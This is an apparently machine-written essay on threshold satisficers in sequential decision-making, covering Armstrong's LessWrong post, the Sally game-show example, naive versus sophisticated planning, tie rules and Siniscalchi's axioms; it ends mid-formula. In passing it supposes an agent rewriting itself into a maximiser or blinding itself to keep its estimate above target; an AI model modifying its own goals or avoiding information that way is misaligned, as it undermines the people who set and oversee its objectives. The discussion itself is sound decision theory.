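# Sophisticated planning by agents that accept any option above an expected-value threshold

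## What is a threshold satisficer, and what does it mean for it to choose in a sophisticated way?

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that the "economic man" of standard theory needs more knowledge and computing skill than real organisms have. He proposed simpler rules based on a payoff level the chooser considers satisfactory.

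A threshold satisficer is a simple agent that accepts any option whose expected value reaches a fixed level, t, and treats all such options as equally good. Its behavior is easy to describe for a single decision, but harder when one decision leads to another, because an agent that plans ahead must account for what it will find good enough later. The plan it ends up with can be worse than one it could have committed to at the start. Hardly anyone has written about this exact case, so working it out requires combining ideas from economics, philosophy and AI safety.

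### Lotteries, trees and plans

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. The toy unit of value here is the paperclip, so a fair coin toss that pays 6 or 12 paperclips has an expected value of ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9.

A decision tree lays out decisions in the order they come up. In the tree below, squares mark choice points, where the agent picks the branch, and circles mark chance points, where the branch is random, with known probabilities.

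```
■ ── stop ───────────────────────── 8
└─── toss ── ● ── tails (½) ─────── 6
             └─── heads (½) ── ■ ── take ─────────────── 12
                               └─── gamble ── ● ── (½) ── 16


└─── (½) ── 0
```

The agent can stop at once with 8 paperclips or toss a coin. Tails gives it 6, and heads gives it a second choice between 12 for certain and an even chance of 16 or nothing.

A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent might reach. This tree has three plans: stop, toss-then-take and toss-then-gamble. Multiplying probabilities along the branches turns each plan into a lottery over final outcomes, with expected values of 8, 9 and 7. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) lists this multiplication as a separate assumption that people frequently violate. A threshold satisficer as defined here never violates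 it, because it considers only the expected value of the final result.

### The rule and its near relatives

The rule comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. It appealed for AI safety because an agent following it would not use up the whole universe to gain a little more utility. Armstrong's example agent gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9 expected utility. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no reason to build more or to keep recounting them.

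So far this only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable. To get a full ranking the agent also needs a fallback rule, which settles what it does when no option reaches t. The default here is that it then takes the option with the highest expected value. Write u for the value of an outcome and E[u] for the expected value of a lottery. The ranking follows in three short steps:

- If two lotteries both reach t, the agent treats them as tied, and min(E[u], t) equals t for both.
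- If only one reaches t, the agent prefers it, and min(E[u], t) is larger for that one.
- If neither does, the fallback rule ranks them by E[u], which is what min(E[u], t) comes to below the threshold.

A threshold satisficer therefore ranks lotteries by min(E[u], t).

One of Armstrong's readers gave the same formula in the comments, along with a similar one, E[min(u, t)], which caps the utility of each outcome at t before averaging. An agent that maximises the second quantity is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility stops rising at t.

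The two differ when a gamble offers a tiny chance of an enormous prize. The reader's example was a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected value is 10, so a threshold satisficer with a target of 9 finds this gamble as acceptable as nine certain paperclips. If value is capped at 9, the prize counts as only 9 paperclips, so the gamble is worth 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far less than nine certain paperclips. The reader found the capped version a more intuitive picture of a satisficer, and it is probably closer to what most people mean by having enough.

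The formulas also disagree in ordinary cases. The capped maximiser values a 90% chance of ten paperclips at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it can still gain by checking its work, the obsessive counting that Armstrong's agent avoids. E[min(u, t)] never exceeds min(E[u], t), because a capped outcome is never larger than u or t. The two are equal only when the possible outcomes are all at most t or all at least t.

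Armstrong's agent is easily confused with a capped maximiser. If it can choose between a 90% chance of an astronomical number of paperclips and a certain 20, both options meet its threshold, so, as someone pointed out in a reply, it is indifferent and needs some sort of tie-breaker. Another reader of the post, who had raised this example, thought a satisficer would definitely prefer the 20, which is what a capped maximiser would do.

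Simon had a third rule in mind, in which each outcome has a payoff of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. For example, the seller of a house might regard any price over $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The chooser then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The average outcome doesn't matter, so a 90% chance of ten paperclips fails the test because it could yield none. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalises the aspiration level as a utility function that equals 1 above the level and 0 otherwise. Maximising expected utility then means maximising the probability of exceeding the level.

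With a target of 9, and counting an exact 9 as a success, the rules compare as follows.

| Lottery | Expected value | Threshold satisficer, min(E[u], 9) | Capped utility, E[min(u, 9)] | Probability of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% chance of 10, else 0 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, else 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

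The threshold satisficer ranks the first three lotteries equally and the certain 8 last, while the capped maximiser ranks the jackpot gamble last. An agent that cares only about its chance of reaching 9 would give up a certain 8 for a gamble that will almost surely leave it with nothing.

### Below the threshold

Satisficing does not by itself specify what an agent should do when every option falls below its threshold. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a satisficer that picks with equal probability among the lotteries whose expected utility is at least t. With three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, it picks each of the first two half the time. If the threshold is above 10, their formula gives every option a probability of zero, so it defines no choice and the agent needs a fallback rule. A commenter on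 Armstrong's post suggested that the agent could then choose as a maximiser would, which is the default adopted above.

There are other rules for choosing when every option falls below t. One extends Simon's two-valued payoffs to whole lotteries and treats everything below t as tied too, so an agent with a target of 9 is indifferent between 8 and 1. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent explores rarely tried actions when none meets its satisfaction level, and sticks with an action that does. Exploration makes sense for a learner, but the agent in the tree already knows all the probabilities. The same paper cites studies of foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake falls short of what they need. Such a forager, needing 9, would choose an even chance of 16 or nothing over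 a certain 8. The default rule ties those two options, since both have an expected value of 8.

### Independence

An agent that ranks lotteries by min(E[u], t) does not fit expected-utility theory because it violates the independence axiom. This axiom says that if an agent likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q, it must also like a mixture of P with any third lottery R at least as much as a mixture of Q with R in the same proportions. With t = 9, a threshold satisficer is indifferent between a certain 10 and a certain 12. If a fair coin toss decides whether it receives that prize or 6 instead, the expected values become 8 and 9, and it strictly prefers the second.

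The capped maximiser, like every expected-utility maximiser, satisfies the independence axiom. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, explains that if an expected-utility maximiser updates its probabilities in the standard Bayesian way and keeps the same attitude to risk, the course of action that looks best at an early choice point still looks best at a later one. An agent that violates independence has no such guarantee, so it needs a policy for cases where its plan and its later choices conflict.

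### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists first met this problem in the study of consumer spending. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who chooses the spending plan that is best by today's judgment but can reconsider it tomorrow. Strotz showed that unless the consumer discounts the future at a constant rate, tomorrow's best plan will generally differ from today's, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

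He described two ways to cope. One is precommitment, in which the consumer removes later options or attaches a penalty to them, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast. (Below, a committable plan is any plan that an agent could carry out if it could bind its later choices in this way.) The other, for people who cannot bind themselves, is consistent planning, or finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) traces the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice to this article.

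Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict, retold by Etchart-Vincent, illustrates the distinction. A person would most like to drink for a while and stop before it does any harm, but will be unable to stop after starting. Abstaining is second best and addiction is worst. The naive (or myopic) chooser starts drinking without considering whether they will be able to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated chooser predicts this, rules out the plan to drink and then stop, and abstains. Etchart-Vincent notes that this procedure is second-best, because the plans it rules out may include the best one.

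Sophisticated choosers plan by backward induction. They work out what they will do at the last choice points in the tree, treat those choices as settled, and move one step back. Siniscalchi describes the underlying idea as holding correct beliefs about one's own future choices, and notes that consistent planning also includes a rule for breaking ties. Exact ties are routine for a threshold satisficer, though uncommon for a maximiser, so the satisficer's forecasts depend heavily on the tie rule it expects its later self to use.

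Resolute choice came later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a resolute agent sticks at every choice point to the strategy it judged best at the outset. McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice, which the encyclopedia associates mainly with people who defend preferences that violate independence and want to make them more palatable in sequential decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can coherently choose against its present preferences to follow an earlier plan.

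A threshold satisficer, which accepts any option with an expected value of at least t, can take any of the three approaches. A naive one adopts an acceptable plan without considering whether it will follow the plan later. A sophisticated one predicts its later choices, uses those predictions to evaluate its present options, and applies the threshold to the resulting values. A resolute one adopts an acceptable plan at the start and carries it out without applying the threshold again.

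In the tree above, with t = 9, the certain 12 passes at the second choice point and the gamble, worth 8, fails. The sophisticated agent therefore predicts that it will take the 12 after heads. That makes tossing worth 9 at the start, against 8 for stopping, so it tosses. The naive agent plans to toss and then take the 12 because no other plan reaches 9, and it later follows that plan because only the 12 passes. The resolute agent adopts the same plan and can follow it without choosing anything it would otherwise reject. All three agents make the same choices because exactly one option passes at each choice point.

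### What the threshold applies to

By convention, the threshold applies to the expected final total. An agent that already holds 4 paperclips accepts an option that adds 5 for certain, because it will finish with 9. If the threshold covered only the paperclips still to come, the same agent would reject that option, however many paperclips it already held.

Second, the agent judges afresh at each choice point. After heads, it compares 12 and 8 with t and ignores the 6 that tails would have brought. It also doesn't try to keep its expected total above t in future. A reply under Armstrong's post explains that an agent with that aim would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached its threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

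*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an alternative to applying a fresh test at each choice. Its agents aim to bring an expected total within a target set, remember that target, and update it at every step so that the original aim stays within reach. The method handles several quantities at once, but it is easy to apply to a single quantity and a target of exactly 9. In the tree above, such an agent has to toss. Since tails yields only 6, the average is 9 only if heads yields 12, so after heads the agent's target rises from 9 to 12, whereas the threshold satisficer's stays at 9. If the second choice point offered a certain 10 as well as the certain 12, the agent with the updated target would still have to take the 12, while the threshold satisficer would find either acceptable.

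## How can applying the same threshold again later defeat an earlier plan?

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. She knows all this in advance.

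```
● ── lose (½) ───────────────── 8
└─── win (½) ── ■ ── accept ─── 9
                └─── refuse ─── 10
```

Sally's only choice comes after a win, so she has two plans. Accepting the 9 makes the game worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target of 9. Refusing it makes the game worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target. Before the toss, she therefore strictly prefers the plan to refuse. After a win, though, a certain 9 also meets her target. BruceyB has her take it, which makes the game worth only 8.5 to her, and concludes that she would rewrite herself as a maximiser before playing.

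The comment's claim that Sally cannot refuse the 9 is too strong. After a win, 9 and 10 are equally acceptable to a threshold satisficer, so she could take either. She ends up with 9 if she stops at the first acceptable offer, as many people imagine satisficers do, because the show offers the 9 first. Another reader of the post remarked that a satisficer's choice, unlike a maximiser's, depends on the order in which it meets its options.

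Foresight doesn't help Sally, because she has nothing to decide before the toss. She expects 9 from the game if she is naive and 8.5 if she is sophisticated, but she takes the same prize either way. The forecast would matter if the host offered her a certain 8.7 to stay out of the game. A naive Sally would still play, while a sophisticated one would find both 8.7 and 8.5 below her target and take the 8.7 under the fallback rule.

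### The branch that drops out

Suppose the host asks Sally before the toss which prize she wants if she wins, and holds her to the answer. She says 10, because only that prize brings the average up to 9. If the host waits until she has won, she has no preference.

The difference comes from the 8 paperclips in the losing branch, which are one short of the target. Before the toss, the winning branch has to exceed the target by one to make up for that shortfall. After a win, Sally stops counting the losing branch, so she has no shortfall to offset. Her tastes have not changed, whereas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Ulysses story, the sirens' song transforms what Ulysses wants.

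Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions that together produce this kind of conflict. The first, which they call Reduction, is that an agent ranks plans exactly as it ranks the lotteries those plans amount to. The second, Consequentialism (not the ethical theory), is that a choice depends only on what could still happen, so an agent makes the same choice whenever it faces the same remaining decision tree, whatever larger tree surrounds it. A threshold satisficer meets both assumptions because it considers only expected final totals and judges afresh at each choice point.

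Changing the prize for losing shows how the two assumptions pull apart.

| Prize for losing | Value of accepting the 9 | Value of refusing it | Sally before the toss | Sally after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5 | prefers to refuse | indifferent |
| 8 | 8.5 | 9 | prefers to refuse | indifferent |
| 9 | 9 | 9.5 | indifferent | indifferent |
| 20 | 14.5 | 15 | indifferent | indifferent |

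After a win she always faces the same choice between 9 and 10, so the last column never changes. But her view before the toss depends on the losing prize. If that prize is 0, neither plan reaches the target, and the fallback rule makes her prefer the plan worth 5.

### How much the good branch has to yield

The general condition follows from the definition of expected value. Let p be the probability of the good branch, g what it yields, and m the expected value of everything outside it, with m below t. The plan is then worth pg + (1 − p)m. This reaches t exactly when

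p(g − t) ≥ (1 − p)(t − m).

The left side is the good branch's surplus over the target, weighted by its probability, and the right side is the bad branch's shortfall, weighted in the same way. Dividing by p and adding t gives the required yield:

g ≥ t + (1 − p)(t − m)/p.

For Sally, p = ½, t = 9 and m = 8, so the winning branch has to yield at least 9 + (½ × 1)/½ = 10, which is exactly the value of the second prize.

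Now suppose she has to win two tosses in a row to reach the prizes, and gets 8 if she loses either. She has a ¼ chance of reaching them, so to meet her threshold of 9 she has to plan on taking a prize of at least 9 + (¾ × 1)/¼ = 12. If she wins the first toss, she is back in the original game and a prize of 10 is enough. After the second win, a prize of 9 is enough. Her threshold stays at 9 throughout, but each win rules out a chance of getting only 8, which the prize no longer has to make up for.

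The later choice can defeat a plan that reaches the target only if the good branch also offers an option worth at least t but less than the required yield. Such an option passes the later test, so the agent may choose it instead of the one the plan needs. In Sally's original game, this range runs from 9 up to, but not including, 10. It widens as the bad branch becomes worse or more likely. In the earlier tree with the coin toss, the range ran from 9 to 12, and the plan survived because the gamble was worth only 8.

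### An agent that raises its target

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works through an example with unequal probabilities. A household's AI butler goes out to buy apples. If it takes public transport, it has a 2/3 chance of reaching the market before closing time and a 1/3 chance of coming home with nothing. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

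The butler aims for an expected number of apples exactly equal to its target, and resets the target once it knows whether it has arrived. A target of 2.5 rises to 3.75 at the market, and a target of 3.5 rises to 5.25. The formula above gives the same numbers: 2.5 + (⅓ × 2.5)/⅔ = 3.75, and 3.5 + (⅓ × 3.5)/⅔ = 5.25. No combination of packs contains 3.75 apples, so the butler randomises, buying two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise.

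A threshold satisficer making the same trip would keep its original target. With t = 2.5, a plan to buy one pack is not good enough at the outset, when it is worth only ⅔ × 3 = 2, but a plan to buy two is worth 4. Like Sally, the agent sets out planning to buy two packs, but one is good enough once it reaches the market, so it may buy only one. With a higher threshold of t = 3.5, one pack is not good enough at the market either, so the agent buys two as planned.

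The butler can also walk, which always gets it to the market. A sophisticated satisficer with a target of 2.5 apples would expect to stop at one pack, so it would value public transport at 2 apples and walking at 3. It would therefore walk and reach its target, so foresight is enough to meet the target when a safer route exists.

The butler gives up Consequentialism when it resets its target. If it starts with a target of 3.5, it arrives at the market with a target of 3.5 after walking but 5.25 after taking public transport, although the market sells the same packs either way. Dima and colleagues call this a memory-based policy because it depends on what the agent remembers as well as on the state of the world.

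### Why the two selves never want opposite things

Sally's earlier and later selves disagree only mildly. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a sharper conflict, in which someone strictly prefers g to f before finding out whether an event happens, but strictly prefers f to g after finding out, whether or not it happens. That person will want to abandon the plan to choose g in either case. A threshold satisficer with the default fallback rule never has this problem.

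To prove it, take two options, A and B, at a choice point that the agent reaches with probability p > 0. If it doesn't get there, it faces a lottery R. Assume that R is the same whether the agent plans on A or B, and that the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

1. Suppose the later self strictly prefers A. Then min(E[A], t) is greater than min(E[B], t). Capping two numbers at t can make them equal but can't reverse their order, so E[A] is greater than E[B].
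2. At the start, the plan to choose A is worth pE[A] + (1 − p)E[R], and the plan to choose B is worth pE[B] + (1 − p)E[R]. The first exceeds the second by p(E[A] − E[B]), which is positive.
3. Capping these two values at t leaves the plan to choose A either ahead or tied. The earlier self therefore does not strictly prefer B.

Conversely, if the earlier self strictly prefers the plan to choose A, that plan has the higher expected value. Since R contributes equally to both plans, E[A] is greater than E[B], so the later self either prefers A or is indifferent.

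So the two selves can differ only in that one cares which option is chosen and the other doesn't. In Sally's game, the earlier self cares. The later self would care instead if losing paid 12 and winning gave her a choice between 6 and 8. Before the toss, the two plans are worth 9 and 10, both acceptable, so she is indifferent. After a win, both prizes are below 9, and the fallback rule makes her strictly prefer the 8. This does no harm, because the earlier self found either plan acceptable.

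Sally's plan therefore fails for a different reason from the potential addict's plan to drink for a while and then stop, which fails because the addict's later self wants to carry on. After a win, Sally has nothing against refusing the 9, but she no longer has a reason to refuse it.

The proof shows that if a threshold satisficer prefers X to Y, it never prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z in the same proportions. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) calls this condition the "weak strict-preference version" of independence and points out that it is too weak to yield expected-utility theory, even with the other standard axioms. A threshold satisficer violates stronger versions of independence.

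The proof relies on the fallback rule. Suppose that when no option has an expected value of at least 9, the agent instead chooses the option with the best chance of paying at least 9, as a hungry forager might. Offered a certain 8.5 or an even chance of 16 or nothing, it strictly prefers the gamble. Now suppose it faces that choice only if a fair coin lands heads, and gets 9.5 if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the plan to take the 8.5 is worth 9 and meets the threshold, while the plan to gamble is worth 8.75 and does not. The agent therefore strictly prefers the plan to take the 8.5 before the toss, but strictly prefers the gamble if the coin lands heads.

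The result also covers only one choice point at a time. With t = 9, suppose heads offers 20 or 9 and tails offers 6 or 5. At the start, the agent strictly prefers taking 20 after heads and 5 after tails, worth 12.5, to taking 9 after heads and 6 after tails, worth 7.5. After tails, it strictly prefers the 6, which belongs to the plan it ranked lower. But the agent can also plan to take 20 after heads and 6 after tails. That plan is worth 13, and at the start the agent finds it just as acceptable as the plan worth 12.5.

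### Does Sally change definitions halfway through?

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that BruceyB's example switches between two kinds of agent, a threshold satisficer and a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The reader argued that the satisficer would be content with the game's expected utility of 9, and the maximiser would not distinguish between 9 and 10 paperclips, so neither would need to change itself. Sally seems to have a problem only because she is a satisficer before the toss and a bounded maximiser after it.

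The objection is right about the bounded maximiser. If value stops rising at 9, the second prize counts as 9, and both plans are worth 8.5 before the toss. The agent is indifferent both before the toss and after a win, so it has no preferred plan that a later choice could defeat.

A threshold satisficer, however, ranks options by min(E[u], 9) both before the toss and after a win. Before the toss, this gives 8.5 for accepting the first prize and 9 for refusing it. The objector's claim that the game has an expected utility of 9 is true only if Sally will refuse the first prize, which is the point in dispute. After a win, she looks like a bounded maximiser because the example offers her no risky prize, and for certain prizes of 9 and 10 her rule gives the same values as a cap on utility.

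The two agents differ when a 90% chance of ten paperclips replaces the certain 9. After a win, a threshold satisficer is still indifferent between accepting and refusing the gamble, but a bounded maximiser strictly prefers to refuse because it values the gamble at only 8.1. Before the toss, the threshold satisficer again values the two plans at 8.5 and 9. It still conflicts with its later self, even though that later self no longer behaves like a bounded maximiser.

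Another commenter proposed solving the problem by building satisfaction into the utility function, which would equal 9 if the expected number of paperclips is at least 9, and the expected number otherwise. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. But the formula is min(E[u], 9), which is the threshold satisficer's rule. The commenter was right that such an agent wouldn't care whether it ended up with 9 or 10 for certain, but it would care before a coin toss that might leave it with 8, and would then be in the same position as Sally.

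## What should the agent predict when its later self will find several options good enough?

Ties hardly matter to a maximiser that plans by backward induction, because tied options have the same expected value, so its earlier calculations are the same whichever one it takes. A threshold satisficer, however, can be indifferent between options with different expected values, such as Sally's 9 and 10 paperclips after a win. The threshold test narrows the options but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones the agent will take.

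Descriptions of sophisticated planning often skip this problem. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, study a gambler who decides in each period whether to stop. Their sophisticated gambler works backward from the last period and at each step takes "the optimal solution", as if there were only one. A threshold satisficer can't finish this calculation without a tie rule, which is an assumption about how its later self picks among acceptable options. Three tie rules cover the main possibilities:

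- **Adverse:** the later self takes the acceptable option with the lowest expected value.
- **Random:** it takes each acceptable option with equal probability.
- **Plan-favouring:** it takes the acceptable option that its earlier plan needs.

### Working backward through a tree

Write W for the expected value that the agent correctly predicts. It calculates W from the end of the tree to the beginning:

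1. At a final outcome, W is the value of that outcome.
2. At a chance point, W is the average of the branches' W values, weighted by their probabilities.
3. At a choice point, the agent keeps every action whose W is at least t.
4. If it keeps any actions, it applies the tie rule to them. W is then the lowest value among them under the adverse rule, their plain average under the random rule, and the value of the planned action under the plan-favouring rule.
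5. If it keeps none, it uses the fallback rule, and W is the highest value available.

Under the plan-favouring rule, if the planned action fails the test, the agent instead takes an acceptable action at that point, or uses the fallback rule if no action is acceptable.

In Sally's game, where losing pays 8 and her target is 9, the tie rules give three different forecasts.

| Tie rule | Average prize after a win | W before the toss |
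|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 9 | 8.5 |
| Random | 9.5 | 8.75 |
| Plan-favouring | 10 | 9 |

Her forecast of how she will break ties affects whether she plays the game. Suppose the host offers her a certain 8.6 paperclips to stay out. If she expects to break ties adversely, she takes the offer, because both options are below her target and 8.6 is more than the 8.5 she expects from playing. If she expects to break ties at random or in favour of her plan, she plays. If the offer rises to 8.8, she also stays out under the random rule. Under the plan-favouring rule she still plays, because only the game reaches her target of 9.

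Ties also mean that improving an option can make the agent worse off. If the winner's choice is between 8.9 and 10, only the 10 passes. Sally would reject the 8.9, so the game is worth 9 under every tie rule. If the host raises the 8.9 to 9, both prizes pass, and the game's value drops to 8.5 under the adverse rule because Sally is then expected to take the lower prize.

The adverse rule is not always a safe worst-case assumption, because it can give a higher W than the random rule when one choice follows another. Suppose Sally gets 8 if she loses a fair toss. If she wins, she chooses between a certain 10 and a second fair toss. If she loses the second toss, she gets 8, and if she wins it, she chooses between 9 and 12.

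- Under the adverse rule, she expects to take the 9 after the second toss, so that toss is worth 8.5. She rejects it and takes the certain 10, which makes the whole game worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.
- Under the random rule, the second toss is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10.5 = 9.25, so it passes along with the certain 10. She takes each half the time, for an average of 9.625, and the whole game is worth only about 8.81.

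Her low opinion of her last choice leads her to avoid it, and so to reach her target.

### How consistent planning settles ties

In Strotz's consistent planning, an agent chooses the best plan that it will actually follow. If its later self is indifferent between two options, that self is willing to follow a plan that includes either, so the planner can treat both plans as available and pick the better one. Strotz didn't spell out this way of handling ties, and his consumer rarely needs it, since a problem with diminishing returns to spending normally has a single solution.

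Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) state the rule explicitly in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*. Their planner finds all the plans its later selves would carry out and picks the one it likes best at the start. Siniscalchi breaks each tie by the agent's preferences at the point immediately before it. If the agent is indifferent there too, Siniscalchi keeps all the tied options and looks to the agent's preferences one point earlier.

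In the two-toss version of Sally's game, she gets 8 if she loses either toss. Suppose that winning both lets her choose 9, 10 or 12.

| When Sally evaluates the plans | Plan to take 9 | Plan to take 10 | Plan to take 12 | Plans that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second win | 9 | 10 | 12 | all three |
| After the first win | 8.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 and 12 |
| Before the first toss | 8.25 | 8.5 | 9 | 12 |

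After the second win, all three prizes are good enough. After the first win, she rules out the prize of 9 because planning on it would leave her below her target. Before the first toss, she rules out the prize of 10 for the same reason. Only the prize of 12 remains, so the game is worth 9 under consistent planning. It is worth 8.25 under the adverse rule and about 8.58 under the random rule.

Siniscalchi separates the assumption about ties from the rest of consistent planning by stating axioms about how an agent ranks whole decision trees. The *sophistication* axiom concerns options that the agent will reject. If at some later point the agent will strictly prefer every option in one group to every option outside it, removing the options outside the group does not change the tree's current value.

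Under the *weak commitment* axiom, an agent that will be indifferent among all its options at the next step values leaving that choice open as much as being able to fix it in advance. A further axiom requires that inferior options at the first choice point not affect the tree's value. Siniscalchi proves that, if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, these three axioms hold exactly when the agent values every tree as highly as the plan that consistent planning selects.

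Sally satisfies sophistication under any of the tie rules, because removing a prize that she would reject doesn't change W. Weak commitment is harder to satisfy. If the host asks in advance which prize she wants and holds her to the answer, the game is worth 9 to her. The open game is worth the same only if she breaks ties in favour of her plan. Siniscalchi, crediting a referee, calls weak commitment "optimistic" about an agent's ability to carry out its earlier plans. This optimistic assumption matters little if exact ties are rare, but whether a threshold satisficer's plan succeeds depends on it.

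An observer can also infer from an agent's behaviour which tie rule it expects. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that an agent may prefer having only the options in set A to having those in both A and B, and value having both sets no more than having B alone. Such an agent evidently doesn't expect to choose from A. By this reasoning, if Sally values the open game at 8.5, the same as a game in which 9 is the only prize for winning, she expects to take the 9.

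Gul and Pesendorfer's central axiom requires a choice from two combined sets to be worth exactly as much as a choice from one of them. Their model has no chance events, but the same comparison applies to Sally's game. The random rule violates the axiom there, because it makes the open game worth 8.75, while the games with only one of the prizes are worth 8.5 and 9.

### Why ties need a separate axiom

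Sally violates *strong sophistication*, a simpler approach Siniscalchi considers that covers ties and strict preferences with one axiom, whichever tie rule she uses. Under this axiom, removing options at a later point makes no difference as long as every remaining option is at least as good as every removed one. Since 9 and 10 are tied after a win, removing either should leave the game's value unchanged, so a game with only the 9 should be worth as much as a game with only the 10. But before the toss, Sally strictly prefers the game with only the 10, because it is worth 9 and the other is worth 8.5.

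Siniscalchi shows that many other agents have the same difficulty. Under certain technical conditions, strong sophistication implies the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if two plans give the same result when an event does not happen, the agent's preference between them should not depend on that shared result. Sally also violates the principle, because she prefers the plan to take the 10 when losing pays 8 but is indifferent when losing pays 20.

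Strong sophistication has this effect because it lets the agent replace part of a tree with a guaranteed prize. If the agent, on reaching some point, would be indifferent between what lies ahead and a guaranteed prize x, then strong sophistication makes x the value of that part of the tree at the preceding point too. The agent can therefore evaluate the whole tree by repeating this replacement. This is safe for an expected-utility maximiser but not for Sally. After a win, she is indifferent between a guaranteed 9 paperclips and a guaranteed 10, but if she replaced the 10 with a 9 before the toss, she would lose the paperclip that brings the game's expected value up to her target.

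Siniscalchi's theorem doesn't apply directly to a threshold satisficer, because it requires that giving the agent a better prize if some event happens always makes the whole plan strictly better. Sally fails this condition. If losing pays 12, raising her prize for winning from 6 to 8 raises the plan's value from 9 to 10, but she finds both equally acceptable. The calculation with the prizes of 9 and 10 doesn't depend on this condition, so it still shows that she violates strong sophistication.

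Gul and Pesendorfer use a similar axiom, under which removing options the agent won't choose makes it neither better nor worse off. Siniscalchi equates this axiom with strong sophistication and considers it too strong for agents whose preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

### Why the best plan is always acceptable

If a threshold satisficer breaks ties in favour of its plan, it can do as well by its own standard as it could by binding itself. To prove this using only the definitions above, let V* be the highest expected value of any committable plan, and let P be a plan that achieves it.

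1. At every choice point that P might reach, the rest of P has the highest expected value available. Suppose some alternative were worth d more, and P reached that point with probability q. Switching to the alternative would add qd to the value of the whole plan, so P would not have been the best plan.
2. If the agent follows P at all later points, the action that P requires now has a W equal to the expected value of the rest of P. No other action can have a higher W, because no way of continuing is worth more.
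3. If any action has a W of at least t, then so does the planned one, and the plan-favouring rule selects it. If none does, the fallback rule selects the action with the highest W, which is again the planned one. (If another action has exactly the same W, assume the agent takes the planned one.)
4. This holds at the last choice points, and therefore at the ones before them, and so on back to the start. The agent follows P throughout and W equals V*.

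The agent ranks this result at min(t, V*), and no committable plan can rank higher.

A satisficer can use any plan with an expected value of at least t, not just the best one, as long as it follows the plan whenever the planned action is worth at least t. If the planned action is worth less than t, the agent takes another action worth at least t or, if there are none, the best one available. Either way, it expects at least as much as the planned action would have given it. Working back from the final choice shows that the agent never expects less than it would from following the plan throughout.

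For example, suppose Sally gets 12 if she loses and can choose 6 or 8 if she wins. She can plan on taking the 6 and switch to the 8 after a win, which raises the game's value from 9 to 10. In the two-toss game, if the final prizes were 9, 12 and 20, she could plan on the 12 without considering the 20.

She does need to remember her plan, or have some other habit that leads her to the same prize. If she uses her plan to choose between the 9 and the 10, her choice can depend on parts of the tree she can no longer reach, even though her preferences don't depend on them.

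### When the agent can't predict its later self

An agent might learn its tie rule from experience. Hu and Zhou imagine a gambler who repeats the same problem and plans each new attempt assuming the gambler will behave as in the previous one. In a problem with T periods, the gambler's choices match those of a sophisticated planner after at most T − 1 rounds. Similarly, if Sally had appeared on the show many times, she would know whether she usually takes the 9.

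Without such a record, she has to decide how to value a choice she can't predict. Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, models an agent that can foresee only a certain number of its choices. Beyond those, in one interpretation of the model, the agent can't predict its later selves or doesn't trust them, so it treats each of their options as equally likely.

For example, suppose Ke's agent foresees one stage and uses a simple average beyond it. It can take 1.8 at once, choose between 0 and 1, or go to a point where it can take 2 or move on to a final choice of 0, 1.5 or 3. It values the final choice at the average, 1.5, so it goes to the next point expecting to take the 2. Once there, it can foresee the final choice, so it moves on and takes the 3. The agent revises its plan as it goes, and its assumption of random choice turns out to be false. Under the random tie rule, the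 satisficer does pick at random, so its forecast is correct.

The agent in Ke's model needn't use a simple average. It values an unpredictable choice among n options, with values u₁ to uₙ, at

f⁻¹((f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ))/n),

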